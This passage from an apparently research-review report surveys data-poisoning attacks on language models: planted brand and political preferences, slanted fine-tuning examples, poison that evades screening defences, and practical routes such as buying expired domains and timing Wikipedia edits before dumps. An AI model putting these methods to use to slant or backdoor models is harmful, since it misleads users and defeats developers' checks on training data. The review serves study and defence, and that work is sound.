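Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows how much of the shift remained, again in percentage points over a clean model fine-tuned the same way. The last column compares the shift at the highest rate with its size before fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Rate of 0.001% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.1% | Share remaining at 0.1% |
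|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 | 14% |

At 1.3 billion parameters, a shift of 11 to 19 points had shrunk to 2 or 3. The model kept 2.3 points with half a million planted tokens and 2.6 points with 52 million, so planting about a hundred times as much text gave the attacker no measurable benefit.

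Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors, by contrast, lasted better in larger models. The most likely reason for the difference is again competition from clean data. Clean fine-tuning data doesn't contradict a backdoor, but it contains many questions and answers about ordinary subjects, and perhaps some even-handed product comparisons, which would teach the model a different way of answering the kind of question on the test. Graf and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Some of the loss could also come from the change in test format, because they tested each pretrained model in the format of its poison but the fine-tuned models in a chat format.

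The format of the poisoned text made little difference before fine-tuning. Labelling the two parts as a user and an assistant, labelling them "Q" and "A", or leaving out labels altogether all produced shifts of 17 to 21 points at the highest rate. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled version left no effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (−0.3 points), compared with 2.6 points for the version with user and assistant labels. This is a problem for a propagandist, because unlabelled text looks most like what people write on the web and is the hardest to filter out. The result also seems to conflict with the agent experiment, in which the effect of ordinary prose far outlasted that of transcripts. But that prose stated a rule directly, while Graf and colleagues' unlabelled texts were still questions followed by answers.

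These models are very small by current standards, and their post-training had a single stage. If the downward trend continued, the shift would vanish in a commercial model, but nobody knows whether the trend continues.

### Brands and false facts in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Graf and colleagues modelled their experiment on a belief-manipulation attack by Zhang and colleagues, who got a more worrying result. Zhang's team planted preferences on 100 comparisons at once. Half were between products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, with the favoured one chosen at random. The other half were factual, and the planted answer was always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. A language model wrote 50 questions for each comparison, 40 for the poison and 10 for testing.

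After fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The effect also appeared in written answers. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both. The training data also included the ordinary web crawl's text about Everest and Texas, which did not fully counteract the poison.

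If the poison was spread evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, well within the range that Graf and colleagues used for a single pair of companies. But the shift Graf and colleagues found almost disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and this attack's effect in models of up to 7 billion. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may matter most. A shift of 2 or 3 points could also pass Zhang and colleagues' lenient test of persistence. It is therefore unclear whether a full-sized chatbot would keep a planted preference.

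### Medical misinformation for five dollars

The most widely reported figures on planted misinformation come from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University added false medical articles to the Pile, a public training dataset. According to TechSpot, they picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. The Pile already mentioned these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team had GPT-3.5 write the misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. The resulting models produced more harmful content on the targeted topics and on other medical subjects.

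The team then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. Unlike Graf and colleagues, who compared probabilities, Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge the models' passages without knowing which model had written them, as Tian and Rizoiu mention in their review of earlier work.

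The rest of Tangermann's headline, "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised", is far too strong for a rise of 4.8%. The result is still important because the poison had an effect without a trigger, on a heavily discussed subject, at a rate of only 0.001%. The dose, a million tokens, is also of the same order of magnitude as the amounts that shifted Graf and colleagues' pretrained models by 10 to 15 points.

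TechSpot quotes the researchers as saying that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Both numbers come from holding the poison rate at 0.001%, so twenty times as much training data requires twenty times as many articles. The original 2,000 articles might be enough if their number matters rather than their share of the training data, as Graf and colleagues' results suggest, but even 40,000 might achieve nothing if post-training removes the effect. Writing the articles costs almost nothing in either case, but the estimate leaves out the work of getting them into the training data.

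The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, and neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt undid the damage. The team had more success with a program that compares medical statements in a model's answer with a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. A political equivalent is hard to imagine, because whether a toll bridge is a good idea isn't a fact that a database can record.

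### Political text added to a finished model

The closest thing to a political test is one of the six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Chinese news that the state had scripted, then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. They compared its answers with those of a version that had only gone through instruction fine-tuning. After 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

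Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes a model whose written answer to a contested political question reversed after extra training. When researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model's answer before the training was yes. Afterwards, its answer was that China is a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". A small organisation could produce as many documents as the training used.

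Propaganda does not account for all of the 80%, however. According to the team's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, continued training on unscripted state-controlled news or general web text also made the answers more favourable, though scripted news had the strongest effect. The fair measure of scripted news's influence is therefore the gap between its effect and that of general web text, which is smaller than the gap between 80% and 50%. The percentage also counts every comparison equally, whether one answer is slightly more favourable than the other or flatly contradicts it.

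Timing is a greater problem, because the 6,400 documents came after everything else the model had learned, with no other text mixed in. Good Authority's article urges caution on the grounds that models are more likely to be influenced by recently added documents. In a real pretraining run, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, including many that take the opposite view. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's political answers, but 6,400 is not an estimate of how many documents a propagandist would have to place on the web.

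Answers in languages other than that of the documents also became more favourable, most of all in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and Chinese in traditional characters. Churina and colleagues saw weaker transfer with false facts. When they trained models in English and asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but more of the wrong ones were unclear instead of matching the planted claim. Planting text in one language may therefore be an inefficient way to influence readers of another.

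Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts instead of state news. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text that included 100 passages from such posts. These passages made up about 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the text. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

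In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that people had been arrested for arson. It did so in one answer after training on the same amount of neutral text, and in three after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the questions didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to those. Results varied a lot between the three training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12. As in the Llama experiment, the posts came at the end of the model's training, so the tiny dose does not carry over to pretraining.

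The more useful finding for propaganda is that the model learned the posts' story of arson arrests independently of the false number, 183. Only 7 of the 15 assertions gave that number, and others gave 13 or 133, so a fact-checker who searched the model's answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the cases. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that spoke of arrests for arson made the model assert arrests in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the false number but the correct legal wording never made it assert arrests.

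Tian and Rizoiu also add evidence that a preference score can mislead. After training eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals, as Graf and colleagues did with companies. In every model, the false capital had the higher probability at least 95.8% of the time on average. They then asked each model a series of yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice among eight cities. The false capital's share of these choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than in models trained on true statements.

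The direct test can also miss an effect. At a lower dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on that test in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 choices that switched from the true capital to the false one. A ten-point shift in a preference score could therefore correspond to either a large change or almost no change in what users read.

### The missing experiment

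We have found no published pretraining experiment that measures a shift on a contested political question in a large, fully post-trained model. Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch, but the models were small and the experiment concerned brands. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and added preference training, but they also studied brands, along with facts that have a right answer. The two political experiments used larger or newer models and examined their written answers, but added the text at the end of training.

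It is hard to guess whether a model's political opinions would be easier or harder to shift than its opinions about cars. There is far more text about a national election than about the relative merits of Citroën and Renault, and much of it compares the parties directly, which should weaken the effect of planted documents. But that text is itself divided, so a modest number of planted documents might be enough to change which side the model favors. Local politics could be an easier target than national politics because there is less text about it, which is also why Uyghur is an easier target than English.

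A useful first step would be to repeat the Chinese state media experiment with the 6,400 documents scattered through pretraining instead of added afterwards, and to put the model through all the usual stages of post-training before questioning it. Repeating the run with more clean text would also test whether dilution weakens the effect. At 13 billion parameters, this would cost about as much as a few of the largest runs in the gibberish study, which a well-funded laboratory could afford but most university groups could not.

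## How many fine-tuning examples does it take to change a model's politics?

Researchers have changed models' political answers with between 26 and about 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Many of these results come from datasets that contained only slanted examples, and an outsider would rarely control a whole dataset. In the clearest result for a mostly clean dataset, from 2023, 52 slanted examples in a dataset of 52,000 made 40% of a small chatbot's answers about Joe Biden negative.

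### Who can reach fine-tuning data?

Developers often pay contractors to write example answers, or they download datasets that others have published. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) therefore imagine an attacker who either works as an annotator or publishes a poisoned dataset and promotes it until a developer adopts it. They concede that getting access is a significant obstacle. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators may also slant the data without meaning to.

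Some datasets accept contributions from anybody. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, give the example of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of hundreds of tasks whose organisers encouraged anyone to submit more. Users can also contribute if a developer trains a model on their conversations. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts users had typed into its website. But a user who supplies only the prompt doesn't control the answer the model learns to give.

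Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service control both the questions and the answers in the training examples, but they change only their own copy of the model. That could still matter if the copy becomes, for example, a newspaper's chatbot.

### Why fewer examples are enough

A planted web page is one of billions in the training data, and later training can undo its effect, as it mostly did with the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. Fine-tuning examples come later and use the question-and-answer format that users will see, and the model usually trains on them several times. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned examples produced the planted error in 92.8% of tests after ten passes through the data, but in only 21.4% after two.

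The model also doesn't have to learn a political outlook from scratch, because pretraining has already exposed it to how people on the left and right write. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides evidence of this. Putting five slanted economics answers into a prompt, without any training, reproduced most of the shift on further economics questions that came from fine-tuning on all 200 such answers. On unrelated subjects, fine-tuning moved the model's answers further than the prompt did.

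### Slanting a model for or against one name

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic. They planted examples that associated the name James Bond with positive labels. With 100 of these, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive, across 13 tasks absent from its training data. When every planted example had a correct label, so that a human checker would find nothing wrong, the model still labelled 55.6% of these texts as positive. The reverse attack, which associated the name with negative labels, succeeded 81% of the time.

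Joe Biden appears in the paper only as an example of a possible target. The experiment also changed how the models classified other people's texts, not what they wrote. The political equivalent would be a moderation tool that lets threats through because they mention a particular politician.

Yan and colleagues poisoned the training data of Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, so that it would describe a chosen subject negatively. Replacing 26 of its 52,000 training examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%. The share rose to 40% with 52 poisoned examples and levelled off at about 45% with 520. Answers about other subjects hardly changed.

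With 520 examples, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but negative answers about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion is harder to shift because the pretraining data contains much more discussion of it. This would fit the evidence on competing web documents, but their results offer another explanation. The model that wrote the poisoned answers was told to be negative, but only 34% of its answers about abortion were, compared with 76.5% of those about OpenAI. Alpaca may have shifted less on abortion because its training examples were less negative.

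### A slant on one subject can spread to others

Chen and colleagues wrote about 1,000 questions on each of six subjects, including immigration, race and science, and paired each question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on either the left-leaning or the right-leaning answers about one subject, then scored the models' answers on every subject from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

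The slant spread well beyond the subject of the training examples. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 also gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Chen and colleagues had removed training questions that touched on more than one subject, so overlap between subjects is unlikely to explain this.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on smaller sets of slanted answers, with no neutral examples mixed in. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved the model's score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7, but a hundred right-leaning ones barely moved it. In a separate test, 1,000 slanted examples mixed with 52,000 general ones still shifted the answers substantially. They did not test 100 slanted examples in a large neutral dataset, so these results don't show whether that few would be enough.

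The scores probably overstate the slant an ordinary user would notice. The prompt for generating answers, reproduced in the paper's appendix, included an instruction to take a distinct political position. The experiment therefore measured which side a model took when it had to choose one, and a model that normally avoids taking sides might show much less slant.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same data to study why the slant spreads to other subjects in four newer Llama and Qwen models. They compared left-trained and right-trained versions of each model and found that about 4% of the neurons, the small units that make up the network, differed strongly whichever subject the training had covered. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-trained model into the original moved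 its answers to the right on every subject. Freezing the neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread by about 20% on average, but the slant on the trained subject remained, so freezing would not stop an attacker who only cares about that subject.

### Results on newer models

Graham and colleagues provide the best recent replication. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that favoured either free markets or government intervention. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, moved an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on a standard mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original.

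More ordinary data had similar effects. Sixty-two business questions with slanted answers produced about three quarters of the rightward shift. Fifty examples about workplace policy that stressed structural causes and the affected employee's point of view produced about 90% of the leftward shift. So a company could change a model's politics by accident. Even a set of deliberately balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

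The shift was much weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the slanted data was mixed with an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained one remained measurably shifted in only two of ten subject areas. Two hundred slanted examples might therefore have little effect in a dataset of 50,000, but Graham and colleagues did not test that.

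An accidental shift may not follow party lines. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both changed in similar ways, showing more support for both gun rights and abortion. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the model to express opinions, or made its answers less coherent.

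| Experiment | Model | Slanted examples | Other examples | Effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T5, 3 billion parameters | 100 | About 5,000 | 92.8% of negative texts with the name labelled positive | To new tasks |
| Yan and colleagues | Alpaca 7B | 52 | About 52,000 | Negative answers on Biden up from 0% to 40% | Very little |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 | None | Large leftward shift, uneven rightward shift | To other political subjects |
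| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 52,000 | Substantial shift both ways | To other political subjects |
| Terry | Qwen2.5-32B | About 100 | None | Changed answers, no clear direction | From sport to politics |
| Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 200 | None | Shift of 0.17 to 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 1 | To most subjects tested |

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used fine-tuning and prompt instructions to give three open models positions on a spectrum from progressive left to conservative right, and found that fine-tuning had a far greater effect. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, poisoned 2% of a model's fine-tuning data to make it refuse questions about chosen subjects, including the Democratic Party. The refusal rate averaged 68% across subjects.

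None of these experiments followed the fine-tuning with preference training and reinforcement learning, as a developer normally would, so it is unclear how much of a slant planted by a contractor would remain in the finished product.

### Making an existing prejudice worse

Poisoning can also build on a bias the model already has. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on data containing 4 to 200 poisoned examples. Each example paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English with a reply that expressed a racist stereotype. The researchers then compared the toxicity of the models' replies to the same prompts in that dialect and in standard American English.

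The larger model was already biased before poisoning, with a toxicity score of 5.3 for the dialect and 0.8 for standard English. With 200 poisoned examples and about 4,000 clean ones, the scores rose to 35.1 and 4.5. The smaller model's score rose from 0.6 to 23.8 for the dialect, but also from 0.3 to 11.5 for standard English.

Abbas and colleagues' results are too erratic to support their conclusions that even minimal poisoning significantly increases toxicity towards speakers of the dialect and that larger models are more susceptible. With four poisoned examples, the larger model's score for the dialect fell to 1.8. With 15,000 clean examples, 50 poisoned ones raised it to 16.6, but 200 left it at 2.4. The smaller model reached 66.1 with the same 200. The experiment shows that 200 poisoned examples can sometimes make a prejudice much worse, but it can't establish the minimum number needed.

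### Can developers screen out the poison?

Screening works against some of these attacks. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example's quality and discarded the low-rated ones. This removed most of the poison and brought the rate of negative answers about Biden back to about that of a clean model. It worked less well for abortion and for poison that praised Biden. Telling the finished Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect.

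In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that screening did not stop. They planted favourable attitudes towards Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism and the United Kingdom, using examples that looked like ordinary short answers to unrelated questions. They tried 11 defences, some of which relied on information that no real developer would have. One defence, a screening model given a full description of the attack and its target, flagged less than 6% of the examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the remainder still named Reagan in 64% of tests that asked for a favourite, compared with 80% when they removed a random tenth of the data instead. Models trained on clean data almost never named him.

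Having another model reword every answer worked better, but its effect varied. It reduced the figure for Reagan to 60% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. The attack also worked on Gemma 4, a 2026 model, but much better for Catholicism (38%) than for Reagan (6%).

This attack needs far more access than the others. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant regardless of dataset size. The method would suit somebody who supplies a whole dataset, but not a contractor who writes a few hundred examples.

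Questioning the finished model worked better than screening the data. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judge model flagged something odd in every test of the simple pro-Reagan attack, but also raised false alarms in 30% of tests on a clean model. It did much worse when the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

### Noticing and correcting a political shift

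A single slanted answer can look reasonable, so testers need to compare answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built a benchmark from 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms. They make the same request about each subject in a pair, such as to criticise it. A judge model then compares the two answers for differences in treatment, such as caveats that appear on only one side. This gives a sentiment consistency score, where 100% means no detectable slant.

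A model could score well by being equally evasive about everything, so a second judge rates how helpful each answer is. Phan and colleagues call the average of these ratings "consistency", which is misleading because a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as one that half-helps both.

Leading models already treated comparable subjects inconsistently in May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for sentiment consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast, the highest-scoring commercial model tested, scored 47.4%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a similar one of Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead.

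This unevenness makes a small planted shift harder to see, and a shift against the existing slant can look like an improvement. Graham and colleagues tested their models on opinion-survey questions, scored so that zero means no partisan lean. The original GPT-4.1 leaned left by 0.05, the left-trained version by 0.07 and the right-trained version by 0.01. By that test alone, the right-trained model would seem the most neutral.

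A developer should therefore compare a model with its own earlier version on each subject, as well as with an ideal of neutrality. Graham and colleagues did this by subtracting the original model's score on each question from the fine-tuned model's score. This comparison is most likely to detect a slant that spreads, because the scores on many subjects change at once. The attack on Biden would be easy to miss unless the test included questions about him.

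Phan and colleagues also turned their comparison into a training method. For each political prompt, a judge compares the model's answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example, and the reward is highest for an answer midway between them. The training software multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer gets a low reward. For other prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. After training on about 1,000 prompts in total, Qwen3-14B improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness, better than any commercial model tested. On a separate benchmark of paired political requests, its score rose from 82% to 98%.

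The paper does not test the method on a poisoned model, so it is unclear whether it would remove a planted slant. The result depends on the two example answers that mark the ends of the scale. If one is more extreme than the other, the midpoint is slanted, and anyone who can tamper with those examples has another way to poison the model. The 50 pairs come from American and other Western politics, so to find a planted opinion about the Harbour Party's toll bridge, somebody would first have to write matched questions about the bridge.

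## Can outsiders poison datasets through expired domains and Wikipedia edits?

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outsider has to get it there some other way. In 2023, researchers showed that someone could have controlled about 40,000 images in a popular dataset by buying expired web domains for $60 a year. This attack works mainly on image datasets, although a related one threatens anyone who crawls the web afresh. The researchers also estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a copy of English Wikipedia. That attack applies directly to language models, and 6.5% of Wikipedia is far more than 250 documents.

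Both figures come from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which appeared at a security conference in 2024. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could tamper with training data and studied the effects. Carlini's team asked whether an unskilled attacker with little money could do it.

### Why a published dataset can change

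A dataset of several billion images takes up hundreds of terabytes, and publishing copies of other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. Many maintainers therefore publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, works this way. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. Split-view poisoning exploits this so that people who download the dataset later get a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

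The simplest way to change the images is to buy an expired domain that hosts them. Owners only rent domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name and serve new content at the old addresses. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware or take over email accounts. A poisoner wouldn't need to know when anyone planned to download the dataset, because every later download would include the new images. The captions are part of the published list, so the poisoner couldn't change those.

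Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets was open to this attack, and later added three that came out in 2023. They counted a domain as expired only if four lookups, made from two places in May and August 2022, all found no record of it. They then worked out what share of the images an attacker could control for $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. These are some of the results:

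| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
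| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | At least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, long enough for some of the first domains on it to expire.

At July 2023 prices, domains holding 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost less than $60 a year.

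### Would anyone have downloaded the poison?

Buying an expired domain can poison a dataset only for people who download it after the purchase. To find out whether people were still downloading these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests that arrived. They answered every request with an error message, so they did not poison any data.

The team's domains received about 15 million requests each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The team counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and those images made up at least half of the address's requests to the domains. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these rules left 64 of 2,401 IP addresses. Even so, the team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned across the datasets. It is unknown how many of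 those downloads were used to train a model.

The team also tested the attack's effect on a trained model. They replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with text. With 1,000 replaced images per target, the model gave the target picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. In a second test, harmless pictures set off a filter for sexual content in 90% of cases. A thousand images is 0.00025% of the dataset, and $60 would buy 40 times as many. But the attacker needs images whose existing captions suit the purpose, and the team allowed up to $1,000 for those.

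### The search for real attacks

Since the weakness had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, the researchers had the original images and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison found two more domains, but their registrations had lapsed without a change of owner.

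They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but that search was much less thorough. By August 2022, about 4.2 million domains in the dataset had at least one changed image, but they inspected only a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes. An attacker who needed only 1,000 images could have used a handful of domains and would probably have escaped notice. The searches, which didn't cover text, are good evidence that nobody had poisoned a large part of these two datasets by 2022, but weak evidence that there were no small attacks.

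### Does the attack carry over to text?

This form of split-view poisoning mostly doesn't affect language models, because publishers of text datasets usually distribute the text itself. FineWeb, for example, is a public dataset of filtered web text from Common Crawl's monthly archives. Anyone who downloads it gets each page's text as it was on the day of the crawl, so someone who later buys an expired domain can't alter that copy.

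A fresh crawl has no such protection. When a crawler returns to a re-registered domain, it saves whatever the new owner serves. The new owner can also add new pages, whereas the buyer of an image domain can only replace images already on the list. If the Harbour Party's supporters bought the domain of a defunct local newspaper, they could fill it with articles in favour of the toll bridge. Other sites would still link to the newspaper, so crawlers could find it easily.

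Crawlers may rarely return to a domain that has been dead for a while, which limits the attack. It also affects only future crawls, because the archives keep the newspaper's old pages, and developers often combine crawls from many years. As of 2026, no published study seems to have measured how much text in recent crawls comes from re-registered domains.

The closest evidence concerns people who poison their own websites. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with scrambled sentences. Another, Poison Fountain, serves readable text and computer code with deliberate errors. The researchers looked for eight websites that Reddit users had identified as serving such material in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

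Three of the eight sites had contributed poison, a total of 564 different documents. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495 of these and the Poison Fountain feed only 14. The other five sites had contributed none, for reasons that included blocking AI crawlers and answering every request with a "too many requests" error.

So a single website can put more than 250 documents into Common Crawl within half a year. But Common Crawl saved only 511 copies from the maze in that time, even though the maze can produce any number of pages, so an attacker who owns one domain can't count on a crawler saving all of its pages. Re-registered domains that still have many incoming links might get more pages saved than these sites, which belong to the tools' developers.

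A page must also get from the archive into a training dataset. Common Crawl saved 36 pages of the maze in two 2025 crawls. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those crawls and found one of the 36. Its time stamp matched the archived copy's to the second, which confirms that text from a site built to waste crawlers' time has reached a dataset meant for training language models. One page is too few to give a reliable rate, and more fluent text may get through more often.

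A re-registered domain could matter much more in a language with little text on the web. CC-100 is a multilingual dataset built by filtering Common Crawl. If a megabyte of planted text got through the filters, it would make up about 0.001% of the dataset's English text but 9.1% of its text in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

### Why copies of Wikipedia were predictable

Outsiders can edit Wikipedia's text without buying anything, and it has long been a standard source of training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, and makes up 1.5% of the Pile.

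In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker adds false text to a Wikipedia article just before software copies the article into a dump, a complete copy of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. Developers usually train on text from these dumps because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from collecting text from the live site. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes, but a false sentence that has already been copied stays in that dump even if an editor removes it from the live article a minute later.

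To time a malicious edit, an attacker has to know when the copying software will reach a particular article. In 2022, copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day, so knowing the date wasn't enough. But the software went through the articles in the same order and at about the same speed in every run, and the Wikimedia Foundation announced publicly when each run began. Wikipedia's edit history is also public, and comparing it with an earlier dump showed roughly when the software had reached each article. From this, Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about 30 minutes of their best later estimate. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, they put the average error at no more than an hour.

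### Too late or too early

An attacker with an imperfect prediction can fail in two ways. If the edit comes too late, the software has already copied the article. If it comes too early, another editor has time to revert it first. For one article, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(edit comes before the copy) × P(nobody reverts it before the copy).

Editing a Wikipedia article earlier makes the attacker more likely to beat the snapshot, but it also gives editors more time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of real edits to estimate how quickly editors revert bad ones, then averaged the chance of success over all articles for many lead times. The highest average was 6.5%.

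This seems low, given that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, but the team chose assumptions that made the attack less likely to succeed. It knew only a range of times when each article could have been copied, so it counted an edit as too late if it was made after the range began, and as a failure if other editors reverted it before the range ended. It also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article, although a determined vandal could repeat the edit.

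In other respects the estimate is generous. The team chose the best lead time with hindsight and ignored Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on vandals, either of which would lower the figure. For ethical reasons the team made no edits, so nobody knows how well the attack would have worked. Estimates for the 35 other languages it analysed ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The calculation also relies on reversion times, which exist only for edits that someone reverted. A subtly slanted sentence that no editor objects to can stay in an article for years and enter every dump, so the attacker doesn't need to time the edit. This approach may be more useful to a propagandist. Carlini and colleagues warn that defences against frontrunning would not catch changes that look valid to human reviewers.

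### Comparing 6.5% of Wikipedia with 250 documents

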